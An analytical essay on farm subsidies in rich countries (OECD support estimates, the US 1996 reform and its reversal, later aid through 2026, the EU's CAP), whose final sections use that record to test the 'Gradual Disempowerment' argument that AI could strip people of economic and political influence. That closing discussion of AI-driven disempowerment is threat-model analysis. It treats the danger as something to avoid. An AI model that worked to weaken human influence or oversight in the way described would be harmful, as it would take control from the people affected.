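For high-income countries, the coefficients imply that the relative rate rises by about 32 percentage points when income per head doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars, and by about 21 points when arable land per head halves. For all countries together, the figures are about 34 and 16 points.

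These regressions don't include farming's share of employment or GDP, the variable that matters most for the dispute about influence. That share usually falls as income rises, so the estimated effect of income also includes the effect of farming's smaller share. A positive coefficient could mean that richer taxpayers are more generous, that a smaller farm sector is cheaper to support, or that farmers left behind by growth lobby harder, and the regressions can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't include farming's share from earlier decades, which would be needed to test the lag reading.

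The results are also probably less precise than the number of observations suggests, because each country appears many times and its policies change slowly, members of the European Union share the same product rates, and world prices affect all countries in the same year. Arable land per head is a better variable than most in one respect, because farm policy has little effect on it and reverse causation is therefore unlikely. But countries with little land per head, such as Japan and South Korea, may differ from Australia in other ways that affect support.

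Anderson and colleagues also review studies of how political systems affect farm protection. The early studies mostly compared countries and found mixed, often weak effects of democracy. They could not rule out that farm policy had influenced the political system, or that something else had influenced both.

Studies that follow countries over time are more informative. Swinnen, Banerjee and de Gorter (2001) found in long historical series that protection increased after electoral reforms that mainly benefited agriculture, such as giving the vote to small farmers and tenants in the early twentieth century. Reforms that gave votes to supporters and opponents of protection alike had no such effect. This is some of the clearest evidence that votes affected farm policy, because it links a specific gain in farmers' political power to a change in policy. However, it comes from a time when farmers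 were numerous and does not show what happened once they were a small share of the electorate.

Olper, Falkowski and Swinnen used the World Bank data to compare changes in countries that became democratic with changes in similar countries that did not. Democratisation raised relative rates, either by reducing taxes on farmers or by increasing subsidies. A change from democracy to autocracy had no effect. If that result is reliable, support can continue after democracy ends, as the persistence reading would predict. However, an autocratic government may have its own reasons to keep farmers content. The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao taxed farmers heavily, but the Soviet Union under Brezhnev and most of communist Eastern Europe subsidised them as incomes rose, even though these countries had no competitive elections.

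Electoral rules may also help a small group keep its influence. Where each district elects one representative by simple majority, farmers can decide the result in rural districts even if they make up only a few percent of the national electorate. Under proportional representation, their votes count roughly in line with their numbers, so theory predicts that rich countries with single-member districts will support farming more. Ideology also appears to matter. Olper (2001) found that, on average, right-wing governments in the OECD protected farming more than left-wing ones.

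### The turn after the 1980s

If support had continued to rise with income, it would be much higher today. Anderson and colleagues say that the evidence up to the mid-1980s would have led one to expect further increases. In high-income countries, income and land per head explain 47% of the variation in relative rates before 1985 and 40% afterwards. The relationship across countries therefore weakened only slightly, even though average support began to fall.

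Anderson and colleagues attribute the fall in relative rates mainly to the European Union, and say that no other high-income countries saw significant declines between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. However, annual tables from the same project show large declines in Switzerland and Iceland. Between 1985-89 and 2000-04, the average relative rate fell from 339% to 157% in Switzerland and from 318% to 136% in Iceland. Anderson and colleagues use a later edition of the data and group these countries with Norway, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, relative rates appear to have fallen outside the Union too, where explanations based on its budget or enlargement cannot apply directly.

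According to Anderson and colleagues, the limited evidence since 1994 suggests that the Uruguay Round agreement of that year did little directly to reduce support, although it may have stopped some governments from raising it further. The agreement is the obvious candidate for a common cause because it was the first to bring farm policy seriously under world trade rules. However, many countries set their maximum tariffs far above the ones they were charging. Countries that joined the WTO later, such as China, had to accept much stricter conditions.

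The agreement's effect is also hard to separate from the intentions of the governments that signed it. A government that already planned to cut support could easily have agreed to limits. In the United States, the Reagan administration pressed for farm talks because it had concluded that it could reform policy at home only by changing international rules. That suggests the farm lobby was still strong enough in the 1980s to block an administration acting alone.

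Within the European Union, the move from price support to direct payments made the cost visible in the budget, and taxpayers pressed for cuts. Enlargement added to the pressure on spending by bringing in millions of poor farmers. Commercial television and radio may also have mattered. Olper and Swinnen argue that mass media inform large, scattered groups who would otherwise pay little attention, which helps consumers in rich countries and farmers in poor ones. They find this pattern in the World Bank data. But commercial broadcasting spread in Europe during the same decades as trade reform, enlargement and the shift to direct payments, so its separate effect is hard to identify.

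Japan and South Korea are a problem for all these explanations. Both accepted the 1994 agreement, both have commercial media, and farming has shrunk greatly in both, yet their support remains far above the European level. They still rely mainly on tariffs and other border measures, which are less visible, and this might explain part of the difference. It is still unclear why European governments gave up this less visible form of support while Japan and South Korea kept it.

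## Case studies of support being cut and restored

A government may cut farm support because farmers have lost influence, because it needs to reduce a deficit or keep a promise made in trade talks, or because prices are so high that farmers hardly mind. One way to tell these reasons apart is to see whether support returns once prices fall or the deficit shrinks, as it should if farmers are as influential as before. The United States provides a good test, because Congress passed a major reform in 1996 and crop prices fell soon afterwards.

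### The farm act of 1996

Before 1996, American farm programmes paid growers of grain and cotton more when prices were low. From the late 1970s, a deficiency payment covered part or all of the gap between the market price and a target price announced before each season. Farm programmes cost the government about 26 billion dollars in 1986, according to *Farm Bills and Farmers* (Lotterman, 1996), a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Concern about federal deficits made farm spending a target for cuts over the next decade. Even so, most farm policy analysts expected Congress to renew the programmes with minor changes.

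Congress replaced most grain support with fixed payments. Each farm's payment depended on what it had received, or could have received, in 1990-95. Payments declined gradually until 2002 and did not rise when prices fell. Lotterman credits the change to two Republican sponsors and the anti-regulatory mood of the conservatives elected in 1994.

Under the act, farmers gave up protection against low prices that they did not need in 1996, and received cash in return. Gardner, in *U.S. Agricultural Policies Since 1995*, explains that crop prices that year were above the supported levels, so the old programmes would have paid much less than the new ones. Farm groups hesitated at first but came to support the bill when this became clear.

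The OECD's estimates from the late 1990s show little sign of a cut either. The American %PSE had fallen from 30% in 1986-88 to 13% in 1995, before the act passed. In 1996 it rose to 15%, and producer support went up from $17 billion to $23 billion.

At the last moment, House and Senate negotiators also deleted a clause that would have repealed all earlier farm laws. Lotterman reports the view that this made it easier to revive the old programmes later.

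### Emergency aid and the 2002 act

Grain prices began to fall in 1997, mainly because foreign demand was weak. Congress responded with emergency payments equal to about 50% of the fixed payments in 1998 and 100% in each of the next three years. A farmer entitled to 10,000 dollars a year in fixed payments would have received a total of about 15,000 dollars in 1998 and 20,000 in 1999, ignoring the gradual decline in scheduled payments. The Congressional Research Service (2001) put the ad hoc aid Congress approved between 1998 and 2000 at more than 17 billion dollars.

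Other payments rose without a vote because the 1996 act had kept a guaranteed minimum price for the main crops. When the local market price fell below it, the government paid farmers the difference. These payments came to 3.8 billion dollars in 1998 and grew as prices fell further. Direct payments of all kinds passed 20 billion dollars in 1999, and nearly 40% of the money for that year and the next was emergency aid. Most of the money therefore came from existing law, as the price reading predicts, but Congress also voted a great deal of new money, as the persistence reading predicts.

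Gardner gives OECD estimates of the American %PSE of 25% for 1999, 22% for 2000 and 21% for 2001. Support was thus higher three years after the reform than at any time in the mid-1990s. (The OECD's recent editions put the figure around 2000 slightly lower, at nearly 20%.)

Trade rules did little to prevent this. Under the 1994 agreement, the United States could spend up to 20.7 billion dollars a year on the kinds of support that the WTO limits, and by its own count it used 10.4 billion in 1998. The Bush administration decided that the emergency payments counted towards the limit, because Congress had granted them in response to low prices. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee said the decision would make it hard for him to support the president's request for trade negotiating powers. According to Gardner, the agriculture department then held back its reports to the WTO for 1999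 and 2000, reportedly to avoid further political trouble.

The budget is harder to rule out as an explanation. The federal government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001, so Congress could be generous to farmers without taking money from anyone else. Elections probably mattered too. Gardner notes that Congress reportedly rushed out one round of emergency payments so that farmers would have the money before the November 2000 election.

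The 2002 farm act made the emergency aid permanent. *2002 US Farm Bill* (Roberts and Jotzo 2001), written for an Australian government research agency, described the drafts. The House and the Senate committee both wanted to keep the fixed payments, extend them to soybeans, and add payments that would rise when prices fell. The House bill authorised 171.5 billion dollars over ten years. The final act included both the fixed payments and the payments tied to prices.

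Before 1996, farmers often had to leave part of their land idle to qualify for price-linked payments. Neither draft restored that requirement. Farmers therefore regained the protection they had traded away, kept most of what they had received in exchange, and remained free of the old planting controls. This is among the clearest cases of a farm lobby reversing a reform, but because money was not short, Congress never tested how hard farmers would fight for support.

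Support still fell under the new act as crop prices rose over the following decade and price-linked payments shrank. By 2016-18 the %PSE was down to 10%, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2019*. In 2014, after several years of high farm incomes, Congress abolished the fixed payments, which reformers had designed as a way out of farm support. It kept support that depended on prices or revenue, the kind the fixed payments were meant to replace.

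### Trade aid, pandemic aid and the payments of 2025-26

In 2018 China and other countries retaliated against new American tariffs by putting tariffs on American farm products. The American government compensated farmers with direct payments of more than 8 billion dollars that year and authorised up to 14.5 billion more in 2019. Algie's *The long-term trend in American support payments to farmers has shifted* gives these amounts and the OECD's estimates of total producer support, which rose by 31%, from 33.8 billion dollars in 2017 to a preliminary 44.3 billion in 2018. If receipts were steady and support in 2016 was similar to 2017, the %PSE rose from about 9% to about 12%.

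Direct payments to American farmers grew during the pandemic, reaching about 46 billion dollars in 2020, a record at the time. But most of this aid lapsed, and crop prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. The payments did not raise the %PSE for more than a few years. According to OECD data in *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* (2025), American support in 2022-24 was slightly below Canada's 8.2% of receipts.

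After 2022 crop prices fell again while costs stayed high, and new aid followed.

| Date | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| For losses in 2024 | Emergency aid voted by Congress | 10 billion dollars |
| December 2025 | "Bridge" payments | 12 billion dollars |
| June 2026 | White House request to Congress for further aid | 11.1 billion dollars |
| October 2026 | Price and revenue payments for the 2025 crop | 13.8 billion dollars |
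| October 2026 | One-time payments for losses in 2026 | 8 billion dollars |

USDA's *Trump Administration Announces $12 Billion Farmer Bridge Payments for American Farmers* (2025) announced 12 billion dollars in payments meant to help farmers until a budget law passed in mid-2025, which increased the standing price and revenue programmes, took effect. Growers received between 8 dollars an acre for flax and 133 dollars an acre for rice, according to Roll Call's *Senate Republicans detail farm aid package components* (2026). Within weeks of the announcement, leading Republican senators were working on a further package, reportedly of about 15 billion dollars.

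In June 2026, the Trump administration requested 11.1 billion dollars in aid for farmers (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump touts $11.1 billion aid request to woo struggling farmers*, 2026). USDA (2026) announced 13.8 billion dollars under the standing programmes, a record for them. The most recent programme is worth 8 billion dollars, and Trump separately promised 5,000 dollars if Republicans kept both chambers of Congress (EconoTimes, *USDA Details $8 Billion Farm Aid as Trump’s $5,000 Pledge Stays Conditional*, 2026). The administration promised farmers 15 billion dollars in the last weeks before the midterm elections (Scripps News, *Trump administration promises US farmers $15 billion in weeks before the midterms*, 2026), though campaign promises may never be paid.

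In February 2026, before several of these announcements, the agriculture department forecast direct payments of 30.5 billion dollars for 2025 and 44.3 billion for 2026, Huffstutter reported for Reuters. In real terms, the 2026 forecast is only slightly higher than the 20 billion dollars of 1999, because consumer prices have roughly doubled since then.

The American figures in the table come from different editions with different methods, so only the large changes mean much. The last row is an analyst's estimate from Pork Business' *Farm Aid Could Total $360 Per Taxpayer*, not an OECD figure.

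| Period | Main development | US %PSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1986-88 | Low prices, high programme costs | 30% |
| 1995 | Last year before the reform | 13% |
| 1997 | Fixed payments in place | 16% |
| 1999 | Low prices, emergency aid | 25% |
| 2001 | Low prices, emergency aid | 21% |
| 2016-18 | Higher prices than around 2000 | 10% |
| 2018 | Trade aid | about 12% |
| 2023-25 | Falling prices, new aid late in the period | 8% |
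| 2025-26 | Low prices, several aid packages | 10-12% |

Each slump since 1998 has brought new aid, as the persistence reading predicts, but the peaks in support have fallen as a share of farm receipts. If the estimate for 2025-26 is right, that share is about half what it was in 1999.

### Money and control over policy

The recent packages are partly compensation for harm the government caused. Farmers did not stop the tariffs of 2018 or the wider tariffs of Trump's second term, both of which reduced their export sales, but they did obtain payments. A Nebraska corn grower told the Spokesman-Review that his earlier relief cheque was about 25 dollars an acre, and added, "We need a trade policy that's coherent, that's consistent." Farmers had less influence in these years than one might infer from the payments, if influence means getting the policy one wants.

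The aid also left most of farmers' losses uncovered. Economists at Texas A&M University, cited by All Ag News, estimate that it covered about 35% of losses on cotton and soybeans and 45% on corn and wheat. The estimate predates the October 2026 payments, which will have raised the share covered. Corn, soybean and wheat growers lost roughly $300 an acre over the three years from 2023 to 2025. The scale of the new aid fits the persistence reading, while the scale of the losses fits the lag reading.

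The federal government ran very large deficits in 2025 and 2026, but farmers still received emergency aid. This is better evidence of farmers' political influence than the aid of 1998-2001, when the government had a surplus to spend. But that influence may depend more on party politics than on the farm lobby. The Spokesman-Review describes farmers as a key voting bloc and part of the president's constituency, and a president from another party might value their votes less.

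### The European Union

In 1992 the European Community cut its guaranteed prices for cereals and beef but did not try to end support. It compensated farmers with payments per hectare and per animal.

Suppose a farmer grows five tonnes of wheat per hectare, the guaranteed price is 150 euros a tonne and the border price is 100. She receives 750 euros per hectare, of which 250 is support. The government then cuts the guaranteed price to 120 euros and pays her 150 euros per hectare. Her receipts and support are unchanged, but taxpayers now provide more of the support and consumers less. If the border price later rises to 140 euros, she earns 700 euros per hectare from her wheat and keeps the payment, for a total of 850 euros, compared with 750 under the old guarantee.

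In the OECD's estimates at the time, the European Union's %PSE was 48% in both 1986-88 and 1992-94, and 49% in 1995. It fell to 43% in 1996, when world prices were high. From 2003 the Union decoupled most of the payments from production. On the OECD's current method, the %PSE fell from just under 30% in 2000-02 to 17.4% in 2023-25. The payments initially compensated farmers for lower prices, but did not keep up with the value of their output.

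In *Strength Without Numbers*, a Berkeley political science dissertation, Ciciora (2019) asks why European farmers kept so much influence after their numbers fell. Between 1956 and 2012, agriculture's share of employment dropped from 25% to under 2.5% in France and from 17% to just over 1.5% in Germany. Spending on the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP) did not fall. In the 2014-20 budget, governments even moved 20 billion euros from a plan for research and infrastructure to farm subsidies.

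Ciciora studies four rounds of reform, using more than a hundred interviews with politicians, officials and farm leaders. They are the 1992 reform, the Agenda 2000 package, the decoupling of 2003 and the reform agreed in 2013. She attributes farmers' influence to four sources:

- sophisticated organisations
- control of the policy space, meaning the places where officials and politicians make farm policy
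- sympathetic public opinion
- the unique nature of agricultural production

None of these depends directly on how many farmers there are or how much they produce, which makes her account the most detailed case for the persistence reading. Roberts and Jotzo describe a similar pattern in the United States, where the agriculture committees of Congress attract members who sympathise with farmers, and farm groups support candidates of both parties. They add that buyers pay more for land when they expect subsidies to continue, so ending support would reduce the wealth of every farmer who owns land. Farmers therefore have a strong reason to defend a programme even if it no longer raises their incomes much.

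Ciciora compares the CAP to a welfare programme whose recipients resist cuts. Farmers usually accepted changes to the rules on how the Union paid them in return for keeping the budget. When their control over policy weakened, reformers could sometimes impose stricter requirements.

Ciciora finds that the core of the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP) could be changed only when reform coincided with another large negotiation, such as trade talks or the admission of new members. Without one, reformers could change almost nothing. Farmers were strong enough to defeat a reform on its own, but weaker when other industries and foreign governments had something at stake. The condition seems necessary but not sufficient, since the Union was preparing to admit new members when it negotiated Agenda 2000, and her chapter on that package is subtitled "New Millennium, Same CAP". Her finding also suggests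 that trade agreements did more in Europe than in the United States.

Her conclusion depends on measuring success by the budget, which held up while the %PSE fell substantially. Both descriptions are accurate, because most of what farmers lost came through prices rather than budget payments. Interviews may also exaggerate the importance of lobbying, since people who took part in a negotiation tend to explain the result by what happened there and overlook world prices.

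In July 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the CAP's separate funds into a single fund for national plans in the Union's 2028-34 budget. About 300 billion euros would be reserved for farmers, compared with about 387 billion for the CAP in 2021-27. The two amounts do not cover quite the same spending, because governments could add money for rural areas from the rest of the fund. A long-term budget needs the agreement of every national government and the consent of the European Parliament, which gives farm groups many opportunities to change the proposal.

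### Cuts that lasted

New Zealand's government abolished most farm subsidies within a few years of 1984, during a financial crisis, while also starting to reduce protection for manufacturers. Support has stayed low ever since. During the slump of the late 1990s, total support in the United States rose from 0.92% of GDP in 1997 to 1.08% in 1999, while in New Zealand it fell from 0.28% to 0.25%, according to OECD data in IndexMundi's *Agriculture support estimate for OECD countries as percentage of their GDP*. The same source puts New Zealand's support at 0.2% in 2009. Farming was far more important to New Zealand's economy than to America's, so a loss of economic weight doesn't easily explain why its farmers lost support. Their reliance on exports is a more likely explanation.

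The United Kingdom may be becoming another case. It left the CAP after leaving the European Union, and its %PSE has since fallen below the Union's. England now caps each agreement under its main environmental scheme at 100,000 pounds, and Scotland is adding environmental conditions to its payments. If European farmers owed part of their influence to the CAP's procedures, British farmers would probably do worse outside it. But FarmingUK points out that the OECD's estimates do not show whether individual British farms receive less public money than comparable European ones.

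Support can also fall without reform. American producer support was 35.3 billion dollars a year in 1986-88 and 33.8 billion in 2017. Consumer prices more than doubled in between, so support lost over half its real value. Algie describes the period as one of almost continual decline, though support surged after 1998. Much of the long-run loss occurred because payments and guarantees stayed the same in dollars, or because farm prices rose and payments were not needed.

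The published case studies probably overstate how often farmers win, because few people write about quiet declines in support, such as a payment that nobody raised for fifteen years. A Congress that reverses its own reform attracts economists and reporters, and a dissertation on farmers' influence starts from the observation that this influence is surprisingly persistent. The cases can show who asked for what and who gave way in a particular dispute, but not how common farmers' victories are or how much Congress would have paid in 1999 if farmers had been weaker.

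### Forecasts of farmers' decline

Observers have predicted for more than fifty years that farmers would lose support as their numbers fell. In 1968 the economist Marion Clawson made this argument in a book excerpted in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Farming areas and small towns had lost about a dozen seats in Congress in 1962, and he expected further large losses after the censuses of 1970 and 1980. The Supreme Court was also forcing states to draw districts of equal population. Rural members could still trade votes with urban members, whose support had been essential to the farm act of 1965, but Clawson thought urban members might one day stop needing rural votes. He asked whether large parts of the farm programmes might then suddenly end.

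Clawson expected the next decade or two to test these forces fully. Two decades later, support made up 30% of American farm receipts. He had also listed reasons for doubt, which proved more accurate than his main argument. Farm organisations and government officials had their own interest in the programmes, and he thought defending an existing programme was easier than winning a new one.

The trade in votes also lasted longer than he feared. Since 1973 Congress has usually put food assistance for poor households in the same law as farm support, which gives urban members a reason to vote for it. In 2025, however, Congress increased farm support in a budget law that cut food assistance. Farmers did not need urban Democrats' votes that time because Republicans had enough votes to pass the law alone.

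Stratfor's *The Agriculture Industry Is Losing Its Voice in American Politics* (2018) made a similar forecast just as the government announced the first trade aid. Stratfor, which sells political forecasts, argued that the farm lobby would keep losing influence as agriculture's share of employment declined, that the government would protect farming less in the long term, and that subsidies could be cut. So far, it has been wrong about subsidies. Over the next eight years, farmers received 23 billion dollars in trade aid, record payments during the pandemic and several new packages in 2025 and 2026. Stratfor was more accurate in claiming that farmers were finding it harder to influence the policies that affect them, since they could not prevent either round of tariffs. The %PSE also fell from 10% in 2016-18 to 8% in 2023-25, though higher prices in the early 2020s probably explain much of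 that.

Forecasts that support would stay high have also been poor. Roberts and Jotzo warned in 2001 that the new farm bill would keep support high until well into the decade. The law restored price-linked payments much as they expected. But by 2016-18, support as a share of receipts had fallen to less than half its 2001 level, because the payments depended on low prices and prices rose.

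## What the farm record can show about people losing economic weight to AI

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others, argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot function without people. A government needs its citizens' work, taxes and consent, and a company needs staff and customers. If AI becomes cheaper and better at most of what people contribute, each organisation gains by replacing them, and each replacement removes a reason to look after them, even if no AI seizes power.

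The losses can also compound. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and voters without wages have less money to spend on influencing it. An interview by Qureshi about the concentration of power makes a similar point, that losing economic power makes people less able to resist losing other kinds of power.

Duvenaud gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025. He attributes democracy to competition between states, in which those that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. He says Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Farm support challenges the next step in the argument, that governments will treat people worse once they stop needing them.

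*Is Democracy a Fad* summarises a different explanation of democracy, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, elites resist democracy unless they come to fear revolt more, or to fear the policies of ordinary voters less. Industrialisation reduced the fear of voters' policies by bringing the preferences of elites and ordinary voters closer together. AI could plausibly increase that fear again, since voters without jobs would want to tax the owners of AI heavily, and also reduce the fear of revolt, since machines could help put one down.

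*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as present-day examples. It argues that their governments have little incentive to look after their citizens because most of the countries' income comes from oil instead of labour. It also says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries that spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government. These two countries are better evidence that people can have money without influence than that governments abandon citizens whose work they don't need.

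### The objection from farm support

Supporters of the hypothesis usually cite aristocrats, kings and oil states as precedents, and farmers seem to be rarely mentioned in the debate. But farmers are a useful test because machines took over most farm work in countries with competitive elections.

In the United States, farming's share of the workforce fell by four-fifths between 1930 and 1970. Congress set up the main farm programmes early in that decline, and average support in rich countries kept rising until the late 1980s. If governments looked after people only while their work was needed, support should have shrunk as the workforce did. When Congress ended price-linked support, farmers got it restored within six years through votes, organisation and public sympathy, which a group can have without being a large part of the economy. Workers displaced by AI would still have votes, far more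 than farmers had.

Pensioners are a second group that fits the objection. Most no longer work, yet a digest in The Political Quarterly describes ageing electorates that push governments to invest less in education and other social needs and to keep inflation low so that pensions hold their real value. Pensioners have gained influence because there are more of them. They have one advantage over displaced workers, which is that nearly every worker expects to draw a pension one day and so has a reason to defend the system.

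A defender of the hypothesis can reply that farmers' influence did decline, but slowly. Petrick and Pushkarev calculate in *A CAP built to last* that the European Union's farm budget per hectare has fallen by about 40% in 25 years, after inflation. That is 2% a year, which few farmers would notice in any single year. Under the current proposals, the minimum budget from 2028 would be about half its level in 2000. Farms have also grown larger, so the budget per farm must have fallen less than the budget per hectare.

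Trade policy also shows signs that farmers' power is declining. The EU once seemed willing to let world trade talks fail over farm reform. The Financial Times article *Is the EU's countryside about to change?* now treats the EU's trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur as evidence that its model of protected family farming may be under strain, and suggests that farmers' long-held power could be weakening.

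Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* describes how a group could lose political influence as it loses economic weight. Tax consultants profit from complicated tax codes and lobby against simplifying them. If AI can handle the codes at a fraction of the cost, the consultants lose their revenue, and with it the money for lobbying. This effect was weak for farmers because output kept growing as the workforce shrank, so those who stayed in farming still had revenue to lobby with. Workers who lose their wages would be in a position closer to that of the tax consultants.

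The lag reading therefore answers part of the objection. It explains why support fell in Europe after the 1980s, but it does not easily explain why support rose in the decades before that, as farmers left the land. To give a stronger answer, the defender has to show that farmers were in a different position from people displaced by AI.

### The farmers who stayed and the workers who left

Most people whose farm work machines took over left farming and did not live on farm subsidies afterwards. Support went to those who remained, and the forms tied most closely to production mainly benefited the largest producers.

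In the AI economy, a company that owns AI systems is the nearest equivalent of a subsidised grain grower with a combine harvester, while a displaced office worker most resembles a farmhand who moved to the city in 1950. How well the government treated the farmhand after he moved depended on his new job and his vote, and the %PSE contains no information about either.

This difference weakens the objection more than any other. The series shows that the producers who remain in an automated sector can keep receiving state support, but not that people whose labour has lost its market value can, because most former farm workers found other work that employers wanted.

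The objection still has some force because many family farmers were both owners and workers. A farmer who bought a tractor made much of his own labour unnecessary, but he kept his land, the income from it and his place in the farm union. His case suggests that it is much less dangerous for people's labour to become unnecessary when they own what replaces it, but few office workers own a large enough share of an AI company to live on.

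### A minority supported by everyone else

When few workers are farmers, the rest can support them cheaply. If 2 workers in 100 are farmers and each farmer receives a $10,000 subsidy, the other 98 workers pay about $204 each.

Now suppose all 100 earn 50,000 dollars a year until AI displaces 60 of them, and the government pays each of the 60 30,000 dollars a year. That costs 1.8 million dollars a year, and the tax rate needed to fund it depends on which incomes the government can tax.

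| Income the government can tax | Amount | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of the 40 people still working | 2 million dollars | 90% |
| Those wages, plus AI output equal to that of the 60 displaced workers | 5 million dollars | 36% |
| Those wages, plus three times that AI output | 11 million dollars | 16% |

An economy with productive AI could easily afford to support a displaced majority if the government could tax the owners of AI. This would be much harder politically than supporting farmers was, because nobody gained much by fighting a subsidy that cost 204 dollars a year. A small group of very rich owners would gain a great deal by fighting a 16% tax or moving their income abroad.

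Greater numbers partly make up for this. A displaced majority could win an election by itself, which farmers in rich countries have not been able to do for generations. If farmers owed their protection to votes, this difference strengthens the objection considerably.

Large groups are also harder to organise. Farmers shared an industry, a set of prices and often a local party, while displaced accountants, drivers and designers would have little in common beyond losing their jobs. Duvenaud adds that they might compete with one another. When people live on a fixed pool of public money, each group gains if another gets less, so each has a reason to argue that other ways of life deserve less. He concedes that the conflict eases if they can get the pool enlarged. Farmers faced a mild version of this conflict, since grain growers and livestock farmers disagree about the price of feed, but rising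 farm budgets made it easier to satisfy both.

People who lose economic weight to AI may also differ from farmers in their politics. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, finds that the American workers most exposed to AI live disproportionately in Democratic electorates, so Democrats would face pressure to act and Republicans could dismiss the losses as mostly affecting the other party's voters. American farm groups long avoided this partisan split by supporting candidates of both parties. Leicht is unsure how much the pattern matters, because anxiety about losing a job usually has more political effect than actual job losses and could spread well beyond the exposed occupations.

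### Whether votes would keep their force

The objection assumes that displaced people would keep the right to vote and that governments would obey the result. The farm record does not test this assumption, because farmers were a few percent of the population in states that still depended on everyone else's work, taxes and military service. A government that stopped holding fair elections to save money on farm subsidies would have antagonised the other 95% as well.

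The farm record tests only part of the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.). It is good evidence against the idea that governments treat each group according to its usefulness. But the paper's argument needs only the weaker claim that governments answer to their citizens as a whole because they depend on them as a whole. Support for farmers can't refute that claim, because the government of every country the OECD has studied did depend on its citizens as a whole.

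Institutions might hold even if the dependence disappeared. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* says that democracy has a "protective belt" of civil society, the rule of law and established political parties, but that these institutions still depend on the underlying distribution of power. For instance, a court can order a government to hold an election, but somebody has to enforce the order.

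Duvenaud thinks that displaced citizens could provoke the loss of their own rights. With no economic contribution to withhold, they would be left with activism and have much more time for it. A state can tolerate roadblocks when most people have to be at work, but he doubts that it could if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do. Governments would then restrict protest, and they would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. In Argentina in 2008, farmers blocked highways for four months after the government raised export taxes. The Senate rejected the increase and the government withdrew it, although the taxes stayed historically high. The state did not collapse, so large protests may be less dangerous than Duvenaud implies. But the farmers were blocking exports that the government taxed, and displaced workers would have nothing comparable to withhold.

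### Food, land and jobs

Unlike displaced workers, farmers also produced something that everyone needs, but those in rich countries could rarely use this as leverage. For much of the twentieth century they produced too much, so governments would have welcomed a cut in production.

The need for food helped farmers indirectly, because voters and ministers worry about depending on imports. Workers displaced by AI could not appeal to that worry. They might appeal to other concerns, such as fairness or fear of disorder, but it is hard to predict which would move voters more.

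Land gave farmers a more solid advantage. It could not move abroad, it tied them to particular electoral districts, and it gained value when the government promised support. AI might make it more valuable. Phipps, in *AI Aftershocks*, a column for farmers, puts farming far down the list of threatened occupations and expects land prices to rise eventually as AI displaces other workers and the children of farm families return to a safer trade. Most office workers have no comparable asset and rely mainly on their skill, whose price AI would reduce.

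Farmers obtained transfers, but these did not stop their sector from shrinking. In the United States, farming's share of the workforce fell below 2% under some of the most generous farm programmes in the country's history. If workers facing displacement by AI had the same success, they would receive payments but still lose their jobs.

Duvenaud similarly expects every politician to promise to protect jobs but none to have a workable way of slowing automation, leaving voters frustrated at each election. But many farmers wanted machines and bought them, so it would be too strong to call the decline of farm employment a political defeat. Displaced office workers are less likely to have chosen the technology that replaces them.

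### A delay of decades and the speed of AI

If people keep their influence for some decades after losing economic weight, those displaced by AI would have that long to secure their position. Whether this is enough time depends on how fast AI changes the economy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that earlier industrial revolutions took decades, whereas AI systems can already draft, analyse, code and advise across many professions.

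Some forecasters expect AI that can do most human work within a few years, and others don't expect it before the middle of the century. If the slower forecasts are right, the change would take about as long as the decline of farming did, and a delay as long as the farmers' would cover much of a working life. If the faster ones are right, most of the displacement could happen before a government had finished its first serious attempt to respond.

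The cause of the delay also matters. If it came from institutions that change at their own pace, such as electoral districts, ministries and party loyalties, it might last about as long after a fast economic change as after a slow one. Displaced workers would then keep their influence as voters for decades, however suddenly they lost their jobs.

American farming lost four-fifths of its share of the workforce in 40 years, and on one estimate support peaked 17 to 37 years after farming fell below a tenth of employment. If that delay was long only because the decline was long, a faster decline would shorten it. If AI had the same effect on other work in 10 years, and the delay shrank in proportion, it would last between 4 and 9 years, or roughly one or two terms of a government.

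We cannot tell from the farm record which of these is right, because the estimated delay varies so much with the threshold chosen. There is some reason to expect a shorter delay with AI. As tractors replaced farm workers, people still drafted laws, advised ministers and ran campaigns, so the institutions that protected farmers stayed under human control. AI could do that work too, so it could change the institutions and the economy at the same time.

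### Whether owning capital would preserve influence

Critics of the hypothesis say that people would stay powerful as owners even if they lost their wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because it is easy to make more systems. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. It adds that the owners don't need to understand the new economy, because they can have AI invest for them.

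Kulveit replied in the discussion below the notes that investors find it hard to own a share of everything during radical technological change, and that property rights and taxes both depend on state enforcement. The critic asked why they would depend on it more than they do today. One answer is that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on investments or public payments has no other income if those fail.

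Kulveit also pointed out that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends it. Duvenaud uses the same example and also cites the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

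Another participant in the discussion objected that the history of monarchy resembles a violent takeover more than gradual disempowerment. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later English monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others.

Owning land seems to have helped farmers, but it did not guarantee them protection, and how much it helped depended on what the rest of the country wanted. The British Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in the 1840s, ending landowners' protection even though they still dominated Parliament. Yet a much smaller British farm sector regained protection in the 1930s.

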